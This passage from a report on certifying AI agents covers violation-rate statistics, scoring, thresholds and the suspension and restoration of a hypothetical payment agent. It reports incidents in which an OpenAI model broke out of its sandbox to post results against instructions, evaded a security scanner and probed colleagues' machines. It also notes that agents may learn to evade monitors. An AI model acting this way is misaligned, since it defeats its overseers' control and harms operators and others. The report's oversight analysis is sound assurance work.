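The estimates above ignore the size of a wrong payment. Counting each serious violation several times would correct this, but it would make the assessor far too confident in the estimate. Suppose the agent commits 2 serious violations in 10,000 tasks and each counts as 10. A standard calculation for 20 violations gives a 95% range of 0.13% to 0.31%. But the assessor has seen only two violations, and multiplying the range for two by 10 gives a much wider range of 0.06% to 0.72%.

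Weights also set how many minor violations count as much as a serious one, and somebody has to justify those ratios. KYA keeps a second trust score for each agent, which starts at 50 and loses 3 points when the agent tries to use a forbidden tool, 10 when it leaks data and 15 when it tries to reach another customer's data. Four attempts to use a forbidden tool therefore lower the score more than a data leak does, which might be right for one company and absurd for another. Abbas and colleagues recommend a separate rate for each severity class, which avoids both problems.

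Once a score has consequences, operators will try to raise it, and an agent that learns from the score may do the same without anyone intending it. Each rule offers shortcuts:

- In the telecom system, further anomalies cost nothing immediately after the first, because the penalty has already reached its maximum.
- In AgentCap, an agent that may still read data can make a hundred harmless lookups and regain the right to send money.
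- In KYA, the twentieth event of one kind adds only 7% as many points as the first.
- In a Bayesian estimate, an operator can add easy tasks. With 10,000 extra questions about invoice status, the 20 violations in cycle 3 become 0.1% instead of 0.2%, which meets the limit.

Assessors can close the last of these gaps fairly easily. If the certificate defines the rate as the share of payments that are unauthorised, and the bank supplies the total number of payments, extra questions don't change the rate. Shortcuts that involve the monitor are harder to remove. An agent that learns to avoid flags might stop making unauthorised payments, or might learn to make them in a way the monitor misses, and its score would improve equally in both cases.

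Companies that score one another have further incentives to cheat. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a company could exaggerate a competitor's faults and play down its own. Their system cannot prevent this and relies on logs to expose it afterwards.

### One score or several

Srivastava refuses to compute an overall risk score and instead keeps a separate status for each claim, insisting that "unresolved" does not mean safe. An overall score cannot represent an unresolved claim well, because whoever computes it must either assign the missing evidence a value or leave it out.

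His rule for rates is also stricter than comparing an average with a limit, because it supports a claim only if the upper end of the uncertainty range is at or below the threshold. After cycle 3, the payment agent's pooled estimate is 0.076%, but the 95% upper bound is 0.102%, just above the threshold, so the claim would be unresolved. After ten good cycles and one bad one, however, the pooled upper bound would be about 0.05%, and the rule would support the claim. Checking the upper bound therefore doesn't remove the need to discard old evidence when the agent changes.

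The main argument for a single score is practical. Nag and colleagues combine their ten scores because ten numbers are difficult to compare across many agents, and a buyer with thirty candidates needs a way to shorten the list. Sharma and colleagues add that a simple weighted sum lets operators see how many points each kind of evidence takes off, and lets companies that exchange scores agree on how to calculate them. A single number also suits software that has to restrict an agent automatically at any hour.

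The comparison can mislead, however. In the AgentAudit test, GPT-5 scored 90 or more on seven tasks and exactly 30 on the other two, which involved a jailbreak and a malicious email. Its average of 80.6 makes it look like a fairly trustworthy model with minor faults, but a buyer whose agent reads email from strangers needs to know about the two low scores.

Automatic thresholds don't require a composite either. Software can check several limits at once and act if the agent exceeds any of them. If it needs a single number, it can use the worst result, as in Baxi's scheme for spending limits, so that strength in one area can't offset or hide failure in another. However, the worst result is a poor measure of an agent's overall quality, and a single noisy measurement can determine it.

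Composite scores are easiest to justify for sorting agents into a queue for human review, where a mistake in the order wastes some time. Each claim in a certificate should have its own estimate. The payment agent's record after cycle 3 could list an unauthorised-payment rate of 0.121%, a range of 0.08% to 0.18%, and a completeness of 100%. Software can compare these figures with the certified limit, and nobody has to decide how much good planning makes up for an unauthorised payment.

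## Deciding whether to renew, restrict, suspend or withdraw

At the end of cycle 3, software can calculate that the payment agent's estimated violation rate is above its certified limit, but people must decide what to do about the certificate and the agent. The assessor can renew, restrict or suspend the certificate, or withdraw it permanently. The operator decides whether to keep running the agent, and may do so without a certificate unless a law, a contract or an insurer forbids it.

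### Five possible decisions

Srivastava lists five decisions, which he calls dispositions, about whether an agent may run. The examples below apply his default rules to the payment agent.

| Disposition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The agent runs within its stated limits | The evidence supports every claim |
| Restrict | The agent runs only under extra conditions | The bank holds every payment until a person confirms it |
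| Escalate | Someone with more authority decides | Reviewers can't keep up with the flagged payments |
| Remediate | The operator fixes a known fault and gets an independent retest before extending use | The bank has blocked several wrong payments |
| Stop | The operator takes the agent out of use, temporarily or for good | A fraudster has received a large payment |

A renewal is a new Deploy decision with its own record and expiry date, so an old authorisation cannot continue just because nobody reviewed it.

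Unresolved claims are the hardest to turn into a decision. Srivastava's rule is that unresolved does not mean safe, even if an operator under pressure argues that nobody has shown the agent to be unsafe. If the harm in question would be severe or irreversible, nobody may choose Deploy until the evidence supports the claim. Without this rule, an operator would do better by not testing than by testing and finding a violation.

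He illustrates the rule with an invented refund agent. Testers force the agent to request 25 refunds above its limit, and none goes through. With only 25 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 13.7%, above the 10% that the organisation chose beforehand, so the claim is unresolved. The organisation then adds a separate authorisation service. An independent reviewer repeats the test with 60 requests, and the bound falls to 6.0%. The agent still can't go into general use, because another claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, has no evidence from realistic operation. The organisation restricts the agent to 5% of customer requests for 30 days.

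The 5% limit alone would not satisfy Srivastava, because it reduces the number of customers at risk without protecting those who remain. A restriction also has to block the harmful action through a mechanism outside the model, with evidence that the mechanism works. Letting the payment agent pay only a few suppliers would not qualify, but having a bank hold every payment until a person confirms it might, if that person is attentive. Srivastava counts human approval as a safeguard only after a test in which someone plants errors and measures how many the approvers catch at their normal workload.

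### Thresholds chosen before the data

For the payment agent, the assessor can apply the limit of 1 violation per 1,000 tasks to a quarter with 10,000 fully recorded tasks. Srivastava's upper-bound test then supports the claim that the agent is within the limit if there are 4 or fewer violations. The assessor can also add the reverse rule and consider the claim refuted if the 95% lower bound is above the limit, which happens at 16 or more violations.

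| Violations in the quarter | Claim | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Supported | Renew |
| 5 to 15 | Unresolved | Restrict |
| 16 or more | Refuted | Suspend |

The assessor has to write this table before the quarter starts, because almost any result meets some threshold. The 20 violations in cycle 3 give an upper bound of 0.29% on the violation rate. If the limit had not yet been set, the operator could propose a certificate for "at most 3 violations per 1,000 tasks" and cite that quarter as proof. Letting the operator choose afterwards which quarter to cite has a similar effect. An agent exactly at its limit has a 3% chance of committing 4 or fewer violations in a given quarter, but the chance of such a result rises to 11% if the operator can cite the best of the last four quarters.

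A limit can also turn out to be too strict. If the company decides after cycle 3 that it can accept 3 violations per 1,000 tasks, it can explain why and apply for a certificate with that limit, but the evidence should come from later quarters. Srivastava allows exceptions to his rules if someone records the reason, the approver and an expiry date, but an exception never changes the status of a claim.

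The table often penalizes agents that are only slightly within their limit. An agent that averages 2 violations per quarter would face a restriction about once every five years through bad luck. One that averages 8 is also within the limit, but would face a restriction or suspension in nine quarters out of ten. Even if the assessor pooled its results, the agent would need about seven quarters without any change to show that it meets the limit. Its operator could reasonably complain, but one quarter's results can't reliably distinguish this agent from one that averages 12 violations, which exceeds the limit and would also land in the middle row in 84% of quarters.

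### Why restoring a certificate should take more than keeping it

Under these rules, a valid certificate stays in force with a restriction after 8 violations in a quarter, but a suspended certificate should stay suspended after the same result.

One reason to use different thresholds for suspending and restoring a certificate is to keep its status stable. If the assessor suspended the certificate above 10 violations and restored it at 10 or fewer, an agent averaging 10 per quarter, exactly its limit, would change status in almost half of all quarters, too often for anyone to plan around. If suspension instead takes 16 or more violations and restoration takes 4 or fewer, the same agent has a 5% chance per quarter of losing a valid certificate and a 3% chance of regaining a suspended one.

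The other reason is that the assessor already knows the agent has failed. Suppose an agent commits either 2 violations per 10,000 tasks or 20. At a routine check of an unchanged agent, the assessor might think there is a 5% chance that it is the bad kind. After a failure and an attempted repair, 50% would be more realistic. Clean test tasks reduce both figures:

| Situation | Before the test | After 1,500 clean tasks | After 3,000 clean tasks |
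|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 5% | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| After a repair | 50% | 6.3% | 0.45% |

An assessor therefore needs about twice as many clean tasks from the repaired agent to be equally confident in it. The 5% and 50% are guesses, but any assessor who trusts a repaired agent less than one without a known failure will need more clean tasks from it.

### When one violation outweighs a good score

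Suppose the bank's spending limit had failed in cycle 2, and one of that cycle's two violations had sent €2 million to a fraudster. The violation rate would still be 0.02%, a fifth of the maximum allowed, and a score based on it would look excellent. Under Srivastava's defaults, a completed harm this serious leads to Stop until someone has reviewed it, whatever the rate. He also allows categorical claims, such as "the agent never completes an unauthorised refund", which a single case refutes.

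The size of the loss from a single grave violation is reason enough to act, but such a violation can also make the past violation rate a poor guide to the future. A fraudster who finds an instruction that works will probably send it again the next day, so the rate may rise sharply above last quarter's average.

The main objection to suspending an agent after a grave violation is that any agent that pays enough invoices will eventually make an expensive mistake, as human clerks do. If every such mistake leads to suspension, the operator has a reason to hide it or call it minor. The certificate should therefore define a grave violation in advance, for example as any unauthorised payment above the spending limit that reaches its recipient. The suspension should last only until the review has established whether the violation can happen again.

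### The payment agent's four cycles

None of the payment agent's actual violations was grave, so the thresholds determine the result:

| Cycle | Violations found | 95% bound on the rate | Claim | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 10,000 tasks | At most 0.06% | Supported | Renew |
| 2 | 2 in 10,000 tasks | At most 0.06% | Supported | Renew |
| 3 | 20 in 10,000 tasks | At least 0.13% | Refuted | Suspend |
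| 4 | 1 in 9,000 tasks, 1,000 without full logs | No useful bound | Unresolved | Keep suspended |

The assessor renews the certificate after cycles 1 and 2 because reviewers read every task, the logs were complete, and the upper bound was well below the limit. Both renewals cover only the old model.

In cycle 3 the certificate should be suspended. The evidence refutes the claim, so a restriction would be too weak, but withdrawal would be premature because the likely cause is a model update that the operator may be able to reverse or repair. The operator can keep using the agent during the suspension if the bank holds every payment until a person confirms it. The operator should have asked the bank to do this as soon as the CUSUM alarm sounded at the 13th violation, which could have stopped the last seven payments.

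Cycle 4 looks like a recovery, but the missing logs leave the claim unresolved. In the earlier example, bank and approval records showed that the cycle contained at most 6 violations. That maximum is still too high, because 6 violations in 10,000 tasks have an upper bound of 0.12%. The operator would also have to find approvals for at least two of the five unmatched payments, which would reduce the maximum to 4.

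Even a count of 4 violations should not be enough to restore the certificate. At cycle 3's rate, the agent would have committed about 18 violations in the 9,000 logged tasks, and the chance of finding one or none would be less than one in three million. Something must have changed: the agent, the invoices or the way violations come to light. Until someone finds out which, nobody can tell whether the improvement will last.

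A suspension also needs a deadline. QSERC certifies management systems, and its policy *Suspension, Withdrawal or Reduction of Scope* treats a suspended certificate as temporarily invalid. If the client doesn't resolve the problem within six months, QSERC withdraws the certificate or narrows it to exclude the parts that fail. For the payment agent, the six months would end with cycle 5. The assessor could then certify it for reading invoices and preparing payments, but not for sending them.

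### Restoration step by step

Srivastava divides the response to a failure into six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. Nobody may record a stage as complete until its conditions are met.

Suppose the operator replays cycle 3's invoices and finds that the new model treats "pay urgent invoices the same day" as permission to skip approval. The operator rewrites the instruction and adds a check to the payment software that rejects any payment without an approval number. In Srivastava's words, "every intervention is a new claim", so both changes need their own evidence. The new check might reject payments whose approval arrived by email, and staff might then type made-up numbers to get suppliers paid.

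Rerunning the 20 failed invoices gives only weak evidence that the fix works. Even if the agent handles all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for similar invoices is still 14%. The fixing team has also seen these invoices and may have repaired only those cases. Srivastava therefore requires a different team to verify the fix when the possible harm is serious. That team might write 299 new invoices with the same conflict between urgency and approval, which would lower the bound to 1% if the agent handled them all correctly. It would then repeat the general test, since the fix could have broken something else. The earlier plan of 4,740 tasks with at most one violation would work for this.

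The last stage requires at least one change to the evaluation itself. Here, the assessor could add the urgent-payment conflict to the certification tasks.

If the agent passes re-evaluation, the assessor issues a new certificate with a new date instead of reinstating the old one. The configuration and the evidence have both changed, and a buyer who sees no gap in certification would conclude that the agent had never failed.

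### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of restoration, although no certificate was involved. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods, and gave some of its staff access. The model did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its earlier evaluations. In one case, OpenAI told it to post benchmark results only to the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions for participants were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. In another case, it deliberately got around a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

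OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these, without waiting for a violation rate. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows entire sessions and can pause them. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

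This was a sensible order of steps, and few companies publish as much about their failures. The evidence for the result is weaker. OpenAI gives no counts, so readers can't calculate any upper bounds. It mentions no outside tester, and OpenAI itself judged the missed actions to be minor. An outside assessor might well have called one of them serious. In that case, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach machines that belonged to other employees.

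OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same unwanted action in a replay. If the action doesn't occur, that may mean only that the model didn't try it, and only an attempt can show whether the safeguard works. If the model tries in 30% of replays, a tester needs nine replays of each case for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

### What US agencies ask for before an agent resumes work

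In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives voluntary advice on such incidents. Its ten practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call these "super intelligence" agents and say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes activity.

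National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the steps for resuming operation after an incident. The organisation rebuilds the system from versions it has verified, including the model's weights, the surrounding code and the tool settings. It patches or reports the weaknesses the agent exploited. It then confirms that monitoring, logging, network limits, permission limits and the shutdown mechanism work, and checks that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Finally, it records the decision to resume and the risk that remains. For incidents during training, the organisation should also avoid recovery methods that make future misbehaviour harder to detect, as training an agent until its monitor stops raising alarms could.

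The practices go further than what OpenAI reported in July, particularly by including a return to verified versions and a written record of the remaining risk. However, they leave the decision to the organisation's leadership and do not specify a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate, so two companies could follow the seventh practice and resume on very different evidence.

The definition of an incident used by NIST, NSA and CISA also leaves out some of what can go wrong with the payment agent. It counts only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. That could include skipping an approval on its own, but not paying a fraudster because of an instruction hidden in an invoice, even though the supplier still goes unpaid. A certificate's rules for suspension should cover both.

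### Who decides

Whoever decides on a suspension should not lose money or status by choosing it. Srivastava bars a high-risk agent's evaluator and business owner from approving it. Certification bodies divide the work similarly. Under TÜV NORD's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, the auditor sends a recommendation to suspend, with a written justification, to the manager responsible for the client.

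AIUC-1 concentrates these roles far more, since AIUC wrote the framework and also tests, certifies and insures the agents. The auditing firm Sensiba says that even the outside auditor's report goes to AIUC. The auditor also depends on AIUC's tests for the most direct evidence of how an agent behaves, which is the evidence that matters most for a payment agent. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

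One such conflict arises before the certificate is issued. According to a page published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC's team helps the client close gaps in its practices and technical set-up, and then tests the result. AIUC therefore judges whether the fixes it advised on have worked, which Srivastava's rule on separate verification is meant to prevent.

The founders reply that AIUC's own insurance business would bear the losses. This is partly convincing, because most certifiers risk mainly their reputation when a certified product fails. But the strength of AIUC's financial incentive depends on the policy. At cycle 3's rate, the payment agent would make 80 unauthorised payments a year. If each were €2,000 and the policy covered only losses above €5,000 each, the company would lose €160,000 and the insurer would pay nothing. An insurer that does face large claims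 can protect itself by raising the premium or excluding certain losses, without making the agent any safer. Srivastava therefore records insurance as a transfer of risk, not a reduction in harm. AIUC could make its reply much more convincing by publishing how many certificates it has suspended after failed retests and how often certified agents lead to claims.

Timing also matters. If an agent like the payment agent in cycle 3 failed a quarterly retest three months after its audit, and its certificate stayed in force until the next annual audit, it could commit another 60 violations before then.

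Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. For agents, a group of buyers could pay for the quarterly retests and receive the results directly. The vendor then couldn't withhold payment from a strict tester, although buyers who rely heavily on an agent may not want bad news either.

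### How users find out, and what suspension costs them

A suspension protects only people who know about it, and older certification systems use public registers. The accreditation body ANAB publishes a list of the certification bodies it has suspended, with the standard, date and reason for each suspension and whether it was later lifted. One entry, for a certifier of energy management systems suspended from October 2025 to January 2026, lists the reason only as "Voluntary", so outsiders can't tell what happened. In aerospace, the certification body PJR records a client's suspension in OASIS, a database the industry shares. The client must then explain the root cause, and it loses the certificate unless it proves within 30 days that it meets the requirements again.

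A register for AI agents would need similar entries, along with the exact configuration and the claim that failed. Software that sends work to an agent could check the register before each task, as a web browser can check whether a website's security certificate is still valid. The software also needs a rule for when the register is unavailable. For a payment, waiting would be safer than assuming the last known status still holds.

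Notice can't depend on the operator's goodwill, because recent delays have been long. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, has an interest in showing that potential victims need better protection. Still, with delays like these, a customer might use a failed agent for almost a whole quarterly audit cycle before learning of the failure.

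Suspension also harms people who did nothing wrong. If a clerk needs ten minutes to process each of the payment agent's roughly 110 daily invoices by hand, stopping the agent creates about 18 hours of work per day, more than two full-time jobs, and suppliers may wait weeks for their money. The company could also lose customers or insurance cover if its contracts or policy require a valid certificate. If the agent instead keeps running with the bank's hold in place, a clerk who takes one minute to confirm each payment needs less than two hours a day. This is a strong argument for preparing a restriction before anything goes wrong, since an assessor whose only options are full approval and a complete stop will hesitate to stop an agent that many people need.

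How widely to suspend certificates depends on the cause of the problem. Suppose a vendor sells the same payment agent to 300 companies and one of them has a high violation rate. If that company's own prompt caused the violations, suspending the other 299 certificates would do a lot of damage for no benefit. If the shared model caused them, the other 299 companies are probably at risk too, even if their reviewers haven't found anything yet. While the cause is unknown, the assessor could suspend that company's certificate and require a hold on payments at the others.
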